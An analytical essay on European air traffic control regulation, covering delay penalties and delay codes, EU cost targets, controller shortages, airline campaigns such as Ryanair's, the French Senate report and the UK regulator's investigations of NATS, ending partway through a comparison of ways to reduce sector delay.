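Very small amounts of delay can determine the penalty. Finland limits the incentive for arrivals at Helsinki to the six causes. The arrival target is 0.14 minutes per arrival for all causes, but the pivot value is 0.01, because Traficom found that almost all the delay since 2013 came from weather, except in a few years with runway or taxiway works. The dead band ends at 0.014 minutes, and the maximum penalty of 1.5 per cent applies from 0.015. With 100,000 arrivals a year, the whole sliding scale between those two values covers 100 minutes of delay. Four flights delayed by 25 minutes each could make the difference between no penalty and the maximum, depending on which cause the delay is coded to.

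None of this proves that providers misclassify delay, and they sometimes use codes that count against them. In November 2024, 98 per cent of the delay at the Paris control centre was coded as special events because of a new control system, according to FABEC's *Capacity November 2024* (2024). Special events are among the six causes that count towards a penalty, so the code could not have helped the provider avoid one. But the new system was widely known, so it would have been hard to blame the weather. A better test would compare storm reports with the codes that providers choose on days when they are also short of staff.

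The existing codes also make it difficult to tell poor planning from bad luck. NATS's *Project Palamon* (2025), a progress report from the British provider, describes a proposal from a working group on delay codes. A new code, J, would cover delay that more planned staff could have reduced. Code S would cover only delay from a late staff shortage, such as sudden sickness, and code C would cover delay from a lack of capacity that more planned staff could not have solved. Not everyone involved had agreed to the proposal by August 2025.

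The proposal would tell regulators what they most need to know, whether a provider planned for too few controllers. But J is not one of the six delay codes in the EU regulation, so unless the Commission added it, a scheme limited to those codes would no longer penalise the delay that a provider could most easily have prevented.

The United Kingdom is outside the EU scheme and has its own capacity incentive under NR23, the price control for NATS from 2023 to 2027, but it has a similar problem classifying delay. In its provisional NR23 decision, the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates NATS, recommended new delay codes from EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission. The Network Manager had not adopted them by August 2025, so staff could not select them when applying a restriction. NATS instead agreed to give the regulator more detail on capacity and weather delay in its quarterly reports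 from 2024, which makes it easier to question a doubtful code afterwards. The EU formula has no equivalent step, although a national authority could ask for the same information.

Misclassifying delays distorts the statistics and deprives airlines of a refund, but unlike raising declared capacity, it does not give controllers more aircraft to handle. A provider that mainly wants to avoid a penalty would probably find it easier to change the delay code, which needs no new workload study and carries no collision risk. Changing the code helps less where all causes count, as in Finland's en route scheme, so providers there should have a stronger financial incentive to declare too much capacity.

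### Whether the money can change decisions

Europe-wide totals for the bonuses and penalties paid in RP2 and RP3 are hard to find, but individual cases show that even excellent results may earn no bonus. In 2024 Estonia had a target of 0.03 minutes and a dead band from zero to 0.06. Its provider had no delay but received no bonus, because only a delay below zero would have qualified. Finland's current plan rules out a bonus, and FABEC's rule would have denied one to all its members after a year like 2024.

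The maximum penalties are large enough to matter to a provider's budget. Fintraffic's 2025 plan has 402 employees and a pensionable payroll of 39.7 million euros, or about 115,000 euros per employee including the statutory pension contribution. The maximum en route penalty of about 755,000 euros would pay for six or seven employees for a year. At the same rate, the 20 million euros in the example of the large provider would pay for about 170. For comparison, DFS took on 140 junior staff in 2025.

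But a provider saves that money only if the extra staff bring delay down into the penalty range or below it. Suppose the penalty reaches its maximum at half a minute of delay and a provider is at a minute and a half. Hiring enough controllers to remove a third of the delay costs money every year and leaves the penalty unchanged. For a provider with persistently high delay, the penalty therefore works like a fixed annual fee, which supports the European Transport Workers' Federation's complaint that providers come to treat delay as just another cost.

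The Finnish authorities also do not seem to regard delay penalties as a serious business risk. When it set the provider's permitted return, Traficom concluded that the provider's risk came mainly from changes in traffic, which could cost it up to 4.4 per cent, and saw no other risk that would justify a higher return. That view is reasonable for a provider with almost no delay, but would be less convincing for one close to the edge of its dead band.

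Providers that expect to finish the year inside the sliding range therefore have the strongest financial reason to inflate declared capacity. By October they know most of the year's delay and can estimate how many more minutes they can accept. The Network Manager has the data to check whether the penalty affects declared capacity. If it does, these providers would be likely to raise their sector limits more often in the last months of the year than providers safely inside the dead band or already certain to pay the maximum.

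## Cost targets and the supply of controllers

Providers in the EU scheme paid about 4 million euros in delay penalties for 2018, a year of very heavy delay. That year they also gained 70 million by spending less than planned and 166 million because traffic was above forecast. These figures, in 2009 prices, come from the *PRB Monitoring Report 2018* (2019) by the Performance Review Body, which advises the European Commission. The report puts the cost of the delay to airlines at 1.7 billion. Given these sums, the rules on cost probably affect staffing far more than the delay penalty does.

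### The cost target

The Commission sets the target for the determined unit cost, which is the planned cost of handling one unit of traffic:

determined unit cost = determined costs ÷ forecast service units

In RP4 the average cost per service unit across the Union has to fall by 1.2 per cent a year after inflation, or 5.9 per cent over the five years. A provider can achieve this without cutting its budget if traffic grows fast enough. The Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) used a forecast that service units would grow by about 2 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate traffic would rise by about 10 per cent over the five years, and total costs could rise by about 4 per cent after inflation.

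Staff account for two thirds of the cost of air traffic services in Europe, according to EUROCONTROL's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025). Half of that money pays for operational controllers, and the rest pays for engineers, administrators and other staff, who outnumber controllers by about two to one. A provider could therefore save money elsewhere, but controller recruitment is unusually easy to postpone because the damage appears only years later.

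Savings in one reference period can also tighten the target for the next. Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, the starting value for each period comes from the actual costs of the previous one, with adjustments for traffic. In its 2023 advice, the Performance Review Body noted that providers had handled more traffic than forecast at lower cost than planned, and concluded that stricter cost targets would have been achievable. It also warned that providers were behind on recruiting and training controllers. A provider that underspent because it had hired too few people could therefore appear to need less money.

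### Who pays when traffic differs from the forecast

If traffic differs from the forecast by up to 2 per cent, the provider bears the whole loss or keeps the whole gain. For the part of the difference between 2 and 10 per cent, it bears or keeps 30 per cent of the loss or gain, and for any part beyond 10 per cent it bears or keeps none. The rest passes to the airlines two years later through a higher or lower unit rate. National authorities may change the percentages, but not in a way that reduces the provider's risk.

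A hypothetical provider with determined costs of 100 million euros a year and a forecast of 2 million service units would have a unit rate of 50 euros. EUROCONTROL's figures imply that an operational controller cost about 197,000 euros in 2024, so a provider of this size would employ roughly 170 of them. For simplicity, the example applies the traffic rule to all the provider's costs, although the regulation exempts a few, such as those of weather services.

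| Traffic compared with forecast | Change in revenue | Provider's share | Airlines' share, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | −€1.0m | −€1.0m | none |
| 6% lower | −€6.0m | −€3.2m | −€2.8m |
| 20% lower | −€20.0m | −€4.4m | −€15.6m |
| 9.7% higher | +€9.7m | +€4.3m | +€5.4m |

This provider loses at most 4.4 per cent however far traffic falls, which is the risk Traficom had in mind for Finland's provider. There was a gain of 9.7 per cent across the Union in 2018. The provider earns this extra money whether or not it has enough controllers for the extra flights, because the charge is the same for a delayed flight as for a punctual one.

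The limit on losses does little for a provider's cash in the year itself. A 6 per cent fall leaves the provider 6 million euros short that year, about the annual cost of 30 controllers, although it later recovers almost half of that. The shortfall was far larger in the pandemic. In 2020 traffic across Europe fell by 57 per cent while providers' costs fell by only 4 per cent, and their borrowing more than doubled. CANSO's *How to manage more traffic in less airspace* says that financial pressure made many providers cut back on recruitment. EUROCONTROL reports that airlines were still repaying the losses through higher charges in 2025. Providers will eventually recover much of the money, but too late to train the controllers they needed when traffic returned.

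### What a provider keeps if it hires too few controllers

For most operating costs, including pay, the provider keeps everything it saves against its plan and covers any overspend itself throughout the reference period.

If the provider in the example employs ten fewer controllers than planned throughout the five years, it saves about 2 million euros a year, or 9.8 million in total, less whatever it spends on overtime. Airlines have already paid for those ten controllers through their charges and get nothing back.

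The delay penalty may cancel this gain. If the maximum penalty is 2 per cent of determined costs, and the vacancies raise the provider's penalty from zero to the maximum every year, it pays 10 million and the saving disappears. But if the provider's delays would incur the maximum penalty even without the vacancies, it keeps the full 9.8 million.

Managers may not be leaving posts empty on purpose. Most European providers are fully state-owned, as EUROCONTROL's *PRC Performance Insight #10* points out, so their managers probably care less about profit than those of a private company would. The same rule also discourages providers that want to hire. If a provider finds in the second year that it needs ten more controllers than it planned, it has to pay them out of its own funds until the next period, unless it can get its plan revised or save elsewhere.

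The regulation treats investment in equipment differently from spending on staff. If a provider spends less on equipment than planned, it normally has to return the difference to airlines. If it spends up to 5 per cent more, it can ask to recover the excess, and a need for more capacity is a reason to allow this. It has no such protection if it overspends on the controllers who will use the equipment.

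The European Transport Workers' Federation proposes that providers treat training as an investment and spread its cost over the years a controller is likely to stay. I think the better argument for this is that, if the investment rules then applied, providers would no longer gain by leaving training places empty, because they would have to return the unspent money to airlines.

### From empty posts to declared capacity

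A controller takes two to three years to train on average, according to CANSO's *Airspace capacity needs better EU regulation* (2024). CANSO also expects many controllers to retire over the next decade and says that few people apply. A provider that is short of controllers in June cannot fix the shortage by recruiting, either for that summer or the next.

A sector that is open twelve hours a day and needs two controllers at a time requires 8,760 hours of work a year. If each controller spends 1,200 hours a year at the screen, the sector needs seven or eight people, plus a few more to cover sickness and training, so ten empty posts equal roughly the staff of one sector.

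Without those ten people, the provider has to merge two sectors at busy times. Each sector might have a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour, and the merged sector 50. If 65 flights are due in an hour, the provider can hold some of them on the ground, which costs it no more than the penalty. It can pay overtime to open the second sector, but the money comes out of its own funds and the controllers get less rest. Or it can declare a capacity of 65 for the merged sector and have one team handle all the flights. For a manager who looks only at the accounts, raising the declared capacity is the cheapest way to reduce the delay.

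Much of the shortage has nevertheless led to delay. The Performance Review Body found that about 45 per cent of en route delay in 2022 arose because providers could not open as many sectors as the traffic required, even though they had opened that many on other days. The *Performance Review Report* (2025) of the Performance Review Commission, a separate body within EUROCONTROL, studied the most congested centres in 2023 and 2024 and found that delay tended to rise where a centre opened its sectors for fewer hours. This suggests that providers as a group did not fully make up for missing teams by declaring higher capacities for the remaining ones.

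The Performance Review Body thought that providers could have avoided the 45 per cent without long-term investment, presumably with better rosters. In its 2018 report, it also reported that some controllers handle more than 90 en route flights an hour in complex airspace, while colleagues in neighbouring centres barely reach half that. The Body wanted providers to stop assuming that more money means more capacity. But such a comparison also puts pressure on the slower centre to raise its declared capacity, which its airspace may not allow.

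### The case against the cost targets

En route delay cost airlines 2.8 billion euros in 2024, which the Performance Review Commission says "by far exceeded savings from pressure on unit costs". Whether that is right depends on which savings are counted. En route services cost 8.1 billion euros that year, and a fall of 5.9 per cent, the size of the whole RP4 target, would save about half a billion a year by 2029. Providers attributed 52 per cent of the 2024 delay, or about 1.45 billion euros, to capacity or staffing. On these figures, the claim holds even if a shortage of controllers caused none of the delay attributed to weather.

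CANSO calculates that the real cost per flight hour in 2023 was 78.4 per cent of its 2003 level. At 2003 unit costs, airlines would now pay roughly 2 billion euros more a year. But total costs stayed about level over those twenty years while traffic grew, so it's hard to say how much of the saving came from economic pressure and how much from spreading the same costs over more flights.

In either case, airlines would gain from more controllers. The 1.45 billion euros would pay for over 7,000 of them for a year, about 40 per cent of Europe's current number, and nobody thinks the shortage is nearly that large. But the provider pays for the controllers, while the airlines get most of the benefit.

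The timing is also evidence against the targets. EUROCONTROL's *Data Snapshot #45 on the long term perspective of ANS performance* says the cost base stayed almost flat from 2012, when the binding targets began, to 2019. Traffic grew strongly, and capacity problems then appeared, mainly because of lower recruitment. The European Transport Workers' Federation says the focus on cost "directly contributed" to the staffing crisis. CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* (2025) also says the cost targets limited providers' investment in capacity, and asks for more realistic ones. Members of both organisations would benefit from looser targets, CANSO's through bigger budgets and the federation's through more jobs and better pay.

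Delay and cost targets can also conflict, as when the Commission told Greece in a single decision to promise less delay and lower its cost targets.

In 2024 the cost per flight hour was the lowest since EUROCONTROL began its comparisons, while the cost of delay, including delay at airports, was the highest on record at 3.9 billion euros. *Beyond the headline ratio*, by the consultancy Egis, presents the two figures together. By themselves, they don't show that cost targets increased delay, because traffic growth alone could produce both. If a provider handles more flights with the same staff, each flight costs less and waits longer, regardless of the cost target.

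### The case against the providers

The Performance Review Body replies that providers had money for controllers and did not spend it. Its report on 2018 calls underspending "one of the reasons for lack of capacity". Its main example is Germany, which had spent less on staff than planned since 2015, although the capacity problems had been known since 2016 and controllers who began training then could have been working by 2018. The Karlsruhe centre had too few controllers to handle its traffic in summer 2018, even though traffic was lower than in summer 2016. Karlsruhe still had the most delay of any centre in Europe in 2024.

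The Body came to a similar view of 2023. The European Commission's news article on that year's results, *Single European Sky* (2024), reports that money was available but that some providers did not invest enough in staff and capacity projects.

A figure in CANSO's own press release seems to support this. The actual unit cost in 2024 was 46.62 euros against a target of 49.48, so providers as a group were almost 6 per cent below the limit they complained about. But unit cost also falls when traffic exceeds the forecast. In 2018 it was 11 per cent below target, while total costs were only 1.1 per cent below plan. Most of that gap came from extra flights, which providers could not have counted on when they decided how many trainees to take.

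Still, revenue from the extra flights, together with the underspend, gained providers 236 million euros in 2018, enough for at least 1,200 controllers even at 2024 pay. Providers would have had to start training those controllers by 2016, without knowing that the money would come. Hiring a controller also commits a provider for decades, while it knows its cost target for five years at most. The federation therefore asks for stable income for long enough to train and keep staff, and I think this is the strongest reply to the claim that money was available.

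The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. Providers may have left budgeted money unspent partly because the cost rules let them keep it. If so, the looser targets that CANSO wants would not be enough, because providers could keep the extra money too. Providers would also have to return that money to airlines if they did not hire controllers.

### Planned and actual numbers of controllers

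Staffing data could help settle the dispute. If tight cost targets were the main cause, providers would have planned for too few controllers from the start. If underspending was the main cause, they would have planned for enough controllers but failed to carry out those plans.

At the end of 2022, there were 2 per cent fewer operational controllers than planned, according to the Performance Review Body's 2023 advice. For the provider in the example, that means three or four people out of 170. That gap is too small to explain delays several times the target, unless it was concentrated in a few places. The figure also does not show why the posts were empty. Spending below plan would not prove that a provider chose to cut recruitment, because a provider that advertises for trainees and finds none also spends less than planned.

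There is better evidence that the plans themselves were too small. The Performance Review Commission reports that, since 2014, the combined capacity plans agreed with providers have never met the required level of service, either for the year of publication or for later years. This fits the argument of CANSO and the federation better than the Body's. But providers might also have planned too little capacity because they expected few applicants, or because delay costs them little.

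Most of the problem doesn't show in Europe-wide totals. There were 17,584 operational controllers in 2024, 2.0 per cent more than in 2019, while flight hours had grown by 1.6 per cent. Relative to traffic, Europe therefore had about as many controllers as before the pandemic, when it was already short of them. But traffic had shifted between countries, with Albania's provider handling 68 per cent more flight hours than in 2019 and Latvia's 32 per cent fewer, and a controller licensed for Latvian sectors can't immediately work in Albania. Five of Europe's 65 centres caused 45 per cent of en route delay in 2024 while handling 11 per cent of the flight hours.

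The useful numbers would be how many controllers each centre needs, plans for and actually has at work, along with the numbers of applicants and trainees who fail. In 2019 the Performance Review Body complained that authorities received even basic staffing data more than a year late, and said reliable, current numbers for each centre did not exist.

Another test is whether delays fall when the Commission relaxes a cost target. It has allowed some providers to exceed their targets to pay for more capacity, and the Body's 2023 advice reports that heavy delays continued in some of these cases. This is evidence against the cost targets as the main cause, but the Commission had revised the RP3 targets only in 2021, so controllers recruited with the extra money would barely have had time to qualify.

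Countries outside the EU scheme are also short of controllers, which suggests that cost targets are only part of the explanation. The airliners.de article *Weltweiter Fluglotsenmangel befeuert Abwerbung über Ländergrenzen hinweg* describes Australia, Canada and South Africa competing for controllers. In BNN Bloomberg's *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026), the head of Canada's provider says the shortage there continues but the delays it causes have fallen drastically. Retirements, long training and the pandemic affected all these countries. I think these factors would have left Europe short of controllers under any rules, and that the cost scheme made the shortage worse by rewarding providers that postponed recruitment.

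Money had become less of an obstacle by 2024. Providers across the wider European area added 809 million euros to their capital and reserves that year and reduced their debts by 608 million. They had 1,015 trainees in initial training, 12.6 per cent more than the year before, and another 1,295 in on-the-job training. If all of them qualify within three years, providers will gain about 770 controllers a year, or 4 per cent of the workforce, before subtracting retirements. The net increase in 2024 was 237 controllers.

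In its advice of September 2023, the Performance Review Body assumed that providers would solve their recruitment and training problems by the end of 2024. But a controller who started training on the day the advice came out could not have qualified before autumn 2025.

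## What airlines ask for and how they press for it

Airlines have good reason to complain, because they pay for air traffic control through charges, can't choose another provider, and bear the cost of late flights when the provider is short of controllers. The penalty that providers pay for delays barely compensates them. The French senator Vincent Capo-Canellas (2026), in *les points de blocage de la performance de la direction des services*, reports that France's provider, DSNA, pays penalties of a little over 7 million euros a year, and that these are capped at 0.5 per cent of its planned costs. He estimates that its delays in 2025 cost airlines at least 840 million euros, which means airlines got back less than one cent for every euro they lost.

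Avoiding French sectors is also expensive. EasyJet told Capo-Canellas that some of its flights between Portugal and Italy detour over Algeria to do so. For 2026, DSNA and EUROCONTROL planned to route about fifty flights a day around the Aix-en-Provence centre, mainly through Italy and Switzerland. DSNA loses income from charges when flights avoid its airspace.

### What the delays cost

IATA (2025) counted 7.2 million flights that European providers delayed between 2015 and October 2025. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* puts IATA's estimate of the cost at 16.1 billion euros in 2024 prices. Airlines bore 9.7 billion of this, and the other 6.4 billion is the value of passengers' lost time.

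IATA explained its method in an update in February 2026:

1. It takes the minutes of en route and arrival delay that providers attributed to causes within their control, including strikes.
2. It sorts the delayed flights into four groups by length of delay, because long delays cost more per minute. Passengers miss connections, and crews run out of permitted working hours.
3. It multiplies the minutes in each group by a cost per minute from research at the University of Westminster. This covers aircraft, fuel, crew, maintenance and passenger costs such as hotels, rebooking and lost custom.
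4. It adds the value of passengers' time, for which it cites EUROCONTROL's rates of 22.34 euros an hour for personal travel and 54.56 for business.

Flights more than an hour late made up 2 per cent of delayed flights but caused 27 per cent of the cost. About 1.1 billion passengers were late by an average of 15.3 minutes, or 280 million hours in total. At 23.50 euros an hour, that comes to 6.6 billion euros, which matches the update's figure for the passenger part of the cost.

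IATA's update raised the total cost to 17.5 billion euros, of which airlines bore 10.9 billion. It covers the whole of 2025 and uses 2025 prices, but it adds less than a million minutes to the earlier 111.5 million. The average cost per minute therefore rose by 8 per cent, from about 144 to 156 euros, which is more than a year's inflation. The cost per flight hour fell from 313 to 213 euros for Greece but rose from 258 to 278 for France. IATA seems to have changed more than the price level, so the total is probably uncertain by at least a billion euros.

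The estimate is too low in that it leaves out flights that airlines cancel because of strikes and the spare time they build into timetables because they expect delays. On the other hand, it measures the cost against having no such delay at all, although IATA itself accepts that a small amount of delay is cheaper than keeping enough spare capacity to prevent it. Some of the lost custom also goes to other airlines, so it isn't a loss to the industry as a whole. Even with these reservations, a cost to airlines of about a billion euros a year is plausible, on top of the charges they pay.

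IATA's *Delays caused by European ANSPs cost EUR 17.5 billion* (2026) reports that traffic rose by 12 per cent in a decade while delay rose by 83 per cent, and attributes the difference to structural problems. There may well be structural problems, but delay grows much faster than traffic when sectors are nearly full, so the comparison alone doesn't show bad management.

### Consultation and charges

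EU law requires each national authority to consult airlines' representatives on its draft performance plan, including the targets and incentives. The authority doesn't have to follow their advice, but airlines can use the consultation to argue for a stricter delay target, a larger penalty or lower costs, and to question the provider's staffing plans. IATA complains mainly about what happens after consultation, and wants providers to deliver the investment and staffing they agreed to when they consulted airlines on charges.

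Britain has a similar process outside the EU scheme. NATS consulted airlines on its business plan for 2023 to 2027 and has since consulted them about every six months on service and investment. It shows them how much traffic it expects, how much it can handle, and how the difference affects delay. Airlines can therefore regularly ask for changes in private, and few of these requests become public.

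Airlines also lobby against higher charges, which is hard to reconcile with their demand for more controllers. On 2 July 2026 Ryanair asked France to recruit controllers without any cap until 2030. A week later it attacked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for doing nothing about delays or "cost inflation" in air traffic control, according to Hotel and Restaurant Times' *Ryanair calls on “useless” von der Leyen to take action* (2026).

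Airlines, like the Performance Review Body, argue that providers already have the money. IATA's *Europe’s capacity cliff*, a note on the delays of 2018, adds that DFS had held back 126 million euros of planned investment. Ryanair likewise wants France to spend its air traffic charges directly on staff, capacity and new systems, instead of subjecting them to the limits on the state budget. Airlines can consistently ask for more controllers and object to paying extra for them, because they believe the charges they already pay should cover the expense.

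### Public campaigns

Airlines for Europe (A4E), which represents large European airlines, usually addresses the EU institutions. Its *Europe departs from another summer of ATC related delays* (2024) reports that flow delay rose by 44.9 per cent in summer 2024 while traffic rose by 6.2 per cent. The group urged the incoming transport commissioner to act on inefficiency in air traffic management.

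Ryanair is much more aggressive and publishes a "League of Delays" that names the worst countries. According to Tourexpi's *Ryanair urges EU governments to reform air traffic control services*, the June 2025 edition listed France, Spain, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, and Ryanair blamed their transport ministers for poor staffing and management. Portugal's provider was within its en route delay target that September, so a place in the league doesn't mean a provider has missed its target.

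The following day, French controllers went on strike. Tourexpi's *Ryanair calls on Ursula von der Leyen to resign* reports that the airline told the Commission President to step down if she would not reform air traffic control. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, later said the strike had forced the airline to cancel 700 flights with 130,000 passengers, according to Travel Weekly. He estimated the lost profit at only about 1.3 million pounds. EUROCONTROL put the cost to European aviation at 120 million euros.

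Ryanair's main demand after the strike was that overflights, which cross France without landing, get the protection that French minimum-service rules give many domestic flights during a strike. Without it, a flight from Ireland to Spain may not take off. Ryanair says it respects the right to strike, but with fewer controllers at work, France could protect more overflights only by cancelling other flights, requiring more controllers to work, or, though Ryanair does not ask for this, giving those at work more traffic.

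### The French Senate report and its uses

Capo-Canellas presented his report to the Senate's finance committee on 24 June 2026. He had heard from the controllers' unions, EUROCONTROL, Air France, easyJet, IATA and others, and had visited four control centres. He concluded that French air traffic control was the worst performer in Europe. Its delays had risen 60 per cent since 2019, to 6.6 million minutes in 2025. They had risen 36 per cent in 2025 alone, when most other providers improved.

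He found several causes. France trained far fewer controllers during the pandemic, taking in four classes of 40 in 2020 but only one in 2022. Training takes about five years, compared with three elsewhere in Europe, partly because every trainee learns en route, approach and tower control. Teams at Aix-en-Provence average 12.5 controllers when they should have 15, so they can't open all the sectors they need. About 30 per cent of French controllers will retire between 2029 and 2035. Equipment is old, and managers can no longer change a roster in the last 25 days before a shift, even if the traffic forecast changes.

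For years, team leaders who expected little traffic also let controllers skip part of their shifts. By one estimate, controllers worked 24 hours a week on average instead of the required 32. DSNA has since installed clocking-in systems at its main centres and replaced the practice with a regulated one.

EUROCONTROL forecasts in the report that, without new measures, French delay would reach almost four minutes per flight by 2030 and cost airlines 1.3 billion euros a year, and some flights could not operate. Avoiding this would take 34 per cent more capacity, from recruitment, redeployment and more flexible work.

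Capo-Canellas recommends about 60 extra recruits a year from 2027, funded by charges that airlines already pay. The Sénat's *Performance du contrôle aérien*, a summary of the report, says that income from en route charges was 100 million euros above forecast in 2025. Capo-Canellas told the committee that France should spend such extra income on recruitment instead of returning it to airlines. At the French cost of 141 euros per controller-hour and 1,312 hours of shifts a year, 60 controllers cost about 11 million euros a year. Airlines would gain overall if these controllers prevented just 1.4 per cent of the delay, although those France trains itself would take about five years to qualify.

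On 2 July, Ryanair used the report to call on the French government to act, and on 9 July it sent the report to von der Leyen. The Portugal News (2026) reports that the airline also repeated its demand for enough controllers to handle the first wave of departures each morning. Early delays matter most to airlines because they carry over to an aircraft's later flights that day.

Ryanair quoted the main figures accurately but selectively. It blamed management and said that France did not have "a funding problem". Capo-Canellas also criticises management, but he found that state budget savings had cut planned staff growth in both 2025 and 2026. Ryanair's own demand to free DSNA from those budget limits implies that money is part of the problem. Its statement also left out that French delay in the first five months of 2026 was about 40 per cent lower than a year before.

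The French Senate's figures on the cost of delay are not fully independent of the airline industry's, so Ryanair is partly citing its own industry when it cites the Senate. Capo-Canellas calculated the cost by multiplying the minutes of delay by 127 euros, a rate from the same Westminster research as IATA's estimate. He also took from IATA the finding that France had caused a third of European delay since 2015. His 6.6 million minutes are roughly 36 per cent of all en route delay in Europe, so they appear to include delay caused by storms, which IATA excludes.

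### Ryanair's complaints about London

Ryanair has also complained twice to a regulator, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), as has Stansted Airport, about the NATS service that guides aircraft to and from the main London airports. Stansted and Luton share part of this airspace over Essex. NATS's licence and the Transport Act 2000 require it to take all reasonable steps to meet demand, so an airline can argue that a shortage of controllers is unlawful.

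In the first complaint, in 2016, Ryanair and Stansted said that NATS had provided too few resources and discriminated against Stansted. This led to an investigation called Project Oberon. Travel Weekly's *CAA rejects claim of air traffic control discrimination against Stansted* notes that the regulator had never used these investigatory powers before. In August 2017, the regulator reported that there had been too few controllers, but that NATS could not reasonably have planned for the combination of sickness, early retirements and fast traffic growth. It found no breach, which it called a "finely balanced decision", but NATS had to carry out a plan of 23 actions.

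Ryanair complained again in September 2018. It alleged that NATS had ignored the Oberon recommendations, favoured Heathrow and possibly misreported the causes of delay. It cited 3 September, when it said one controller's sickness had closed the whole of the Essex airspace for nearly three hours. Stansted also complained, in January 2019. It said that delay attributable to NATS in the first nine months of 2018 was more than three times the total for 2016, and that NATS had known of the airport's growth plans since at least 2015.

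The CAA's *Investigation under s.34 of the Transport Act 2000* (2021), the final decision in Project Palamon, rejected most of this. NATS had carried out all 23 actions. A EUROCONTROL unit found that NATS's delay codes followed the guidelines, and the regulator's own analysis found no sign of systematic miscoding. The regulator did criticise NATS for measuring staff shortages against its planned roster instead of actual demand, because a provider that plans too few controllers can meet its plan and still cause delay. Stansted had more staffing and capacity delay per flight than Heathrow, but the regulator attributed this to differences between the airports, since Stansted is limited mainly by its airspace and Heathrow by its runways.

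The staffing complaint succeeded because staffing problems returned during the investigation. Staffing delay at Stansted fell from 17,041 minutes in 2016 to 34 in 2017 and 124 in 2018, then jumped to 29,281 in 2019. NATS said the two good years had depended on controllers volunteering for more overtime. Long-term sickness rose in 2019, and NATS's own forecasts showed a staff shortage until 2023. The regulator decided that sickness, retirements and slow training were by then foreseeable, and that NATS had breached its duties from January 2019 to March 2020.

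By the time of the decision, in February 2021, the pandemic had removed most of the traffic. The regulator made recommendations but took no enforcement action. It estimated that the staffing delay cost airlines and passengers at the two airports 5 to 9 million pounds in each bad year. It also said that some delay is normal, because more controllers mean higher charges.

NATS sent its last planned progress report in August 2025. The number of controllers qualified for Stansted had risen from 26 in summer 2019 to 35, and for Luton from 24 to 31. Most of the improvement came from training the same people for more airports, since the total number of controllers rose by only 3 per cent, to 118. NATS forecast that it would have enough controllers for the rest of the period to 2027. But it had needed 540 extra shifts between January and July, so it still relied partly on controllers' willingness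 to work more.

The complaints probably helped. They produced public evidence about staffing that airlines could not have obtained on their own, and qualifications for Stansted and Luton increased. But Ryanair waited more than two years for a decision on its second complaint, and the decision brought no penalty or compensation.

### More supply or more traffic per controller

An airline that wants less delay can ask for more supply, such as more controllers, more open sectors, fewer strikes or better equipment. It can also ask for each controller to handle more traffic at a time, which is the request most likely to conflict with safety. Almost all of airlines' public demands are for more supply.

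| Demand | Made by | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped recruitment until 2030, shorter training | Ryanair | More controllers |
| Enough staff for the first wave of departures | Ryanair, in The Portugal News | More open sectors in the morning |
| Protection for overflights | Ryanair | Fewer delays and cancellations in strikes |
| Replacement of old equipment | Ryanair | Fewer failures, possibly less work per aircraft |
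| Delivery of agreed staffing and investment | IATA | More controllers and better systems |
| Review of rosters and working practices | Ryanair | Depends on the practice |

Documented requests for more traffic per controller are hard to find. In the statements discussed here, no airline asks a provider to raise a sector's declared capacity or to make controllers accept more aircraft at once. The clearest advice to raise sector capacities comes from the Network Manager.

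The closest Ryanair comes to asking for higher sector limits is its call for "a full review of rostering and operational practices to improve productivity and capacity". A4E said in 2024 that "we are not doing enough with what we have to prevent delays". Both statements are vague enough to include higher sector limits, but neither mentions them. After the delays of 2018, IATA complained that controllers were "spending fewer hours actually controlling aircraft", which is about hours at the screen, not how busy those hours are.

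The word "productivity" causes much of the ambiguity. Capo-Canellas gives France's figure for 2024 as 0.81, against a European average of 0.98, 1.19 for the United Kingdom and 2.23 for the Maastricht centre. He describes these as flights per controller-hour, but EUROCONTROL measures hours of flight handled per hour that controllers are on duty. Those on-duty hours include quiet nights and breaks as well as the busiest hour of the summer.

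A provider can therefore raise productivity without making any busy sector busier. Suppose two neighbouring sectors each have two controllers for eight hours. Each sector contains an average of eight aircraft during four busy hours and two during four quiet ones. That makes 80 flight-hours for 32 controller-hours, or 2.5 flight-hours per controller-hour. If one team handles both sectors in the quiet hours, the same traffic needs 24 controller-hours, and productivity rises to 3.3. No team handles more than the busy-hour average of eight aircraft, and the provider can use the eight spare controller-hours at another time.

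IATA's comments on Germany also concern controllers' rosters and their cost. It says that productivity fell at every DFS centre because controllers' hours on duty rose by 8 per cent while traffic declined, and it blames heavy use of overtime. IATA accepts that sector limits exist for safety, writing that when traffic exceeds capacity, aircraft must wait "to ensure that safety is preserved".

The lack of public requests for more aircraft per controller is only weak evidence that airlines never ask for this. A public campaign would look reckless, and an airline could raise the matter more discreetly in a consultation or a call to a flow desk. Airlines also don't need to ask, since a provider can respond to a demand for less delay by accepting more traffic with the same number of controllers.

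The CAA noted that NATS had raised its monitoring values in Essex after replacing paper flight strips with an electronic system, and it counted this among NATS's efforts to provide more capacity. If the new system reduced the work per aircraft, the higher limit could be as safe as the old one. But the example shows that a complaint about delay can lead a regulator to treat a higher limit as a sign of good performance.

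The Aix-en-Provence centre caused almost half of French delay in 2025. DSNA and EUROCONTROL found that teams in its eastern group of sectors restricted traffic differently from teams elsewhere, and that this explained a substantial part of the delay. In March 2026, after talks with staff, DSNA introduced a plan that controlled more closely when teams could restrict traffic. Delay at the centre then fell considerably, though the diversions through Italy and Switzerland may also have helped. The Aix teams may have been restricting traffic more than safety required, or they may have had good reason to be careful with 12.5 controllers instead of 15.

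## How a provider can cut delay, and when that means raising the declared number

A slightly higher declared number can remove much of the delay, as in the earlier queue example. A provider's other options are easier to compare for a milder peak, in which demand to enter a sector is 44 flights an hour for two hours and 30 an hour after that. With a declared capacity of 40, the queue peaks at eight flights and clears 48 minutes after the peak ends. An average of four flights wait over the full 168 minutes, so total delay is 672 minutes.

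With a declared capacity of 42, the queue peaks at four and clears in 20 minutes, and total delay is 280 minutes. The 5 per cent rise removes 58 per cent of the delay. Airlines save about 47,000 euros in one afternoon, using the earlier rough figure of 120 euros a minute, and the provider spends nothing on controllers, equipment or new routes.

The provider has other ways to reduce the same delay:

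| Response | Total delay, minutes | Most flights an hour for one team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the declared capacity at 40 | 672 | 40 |
| Send two of the 44 flights an hour another way | 288 | 40 |
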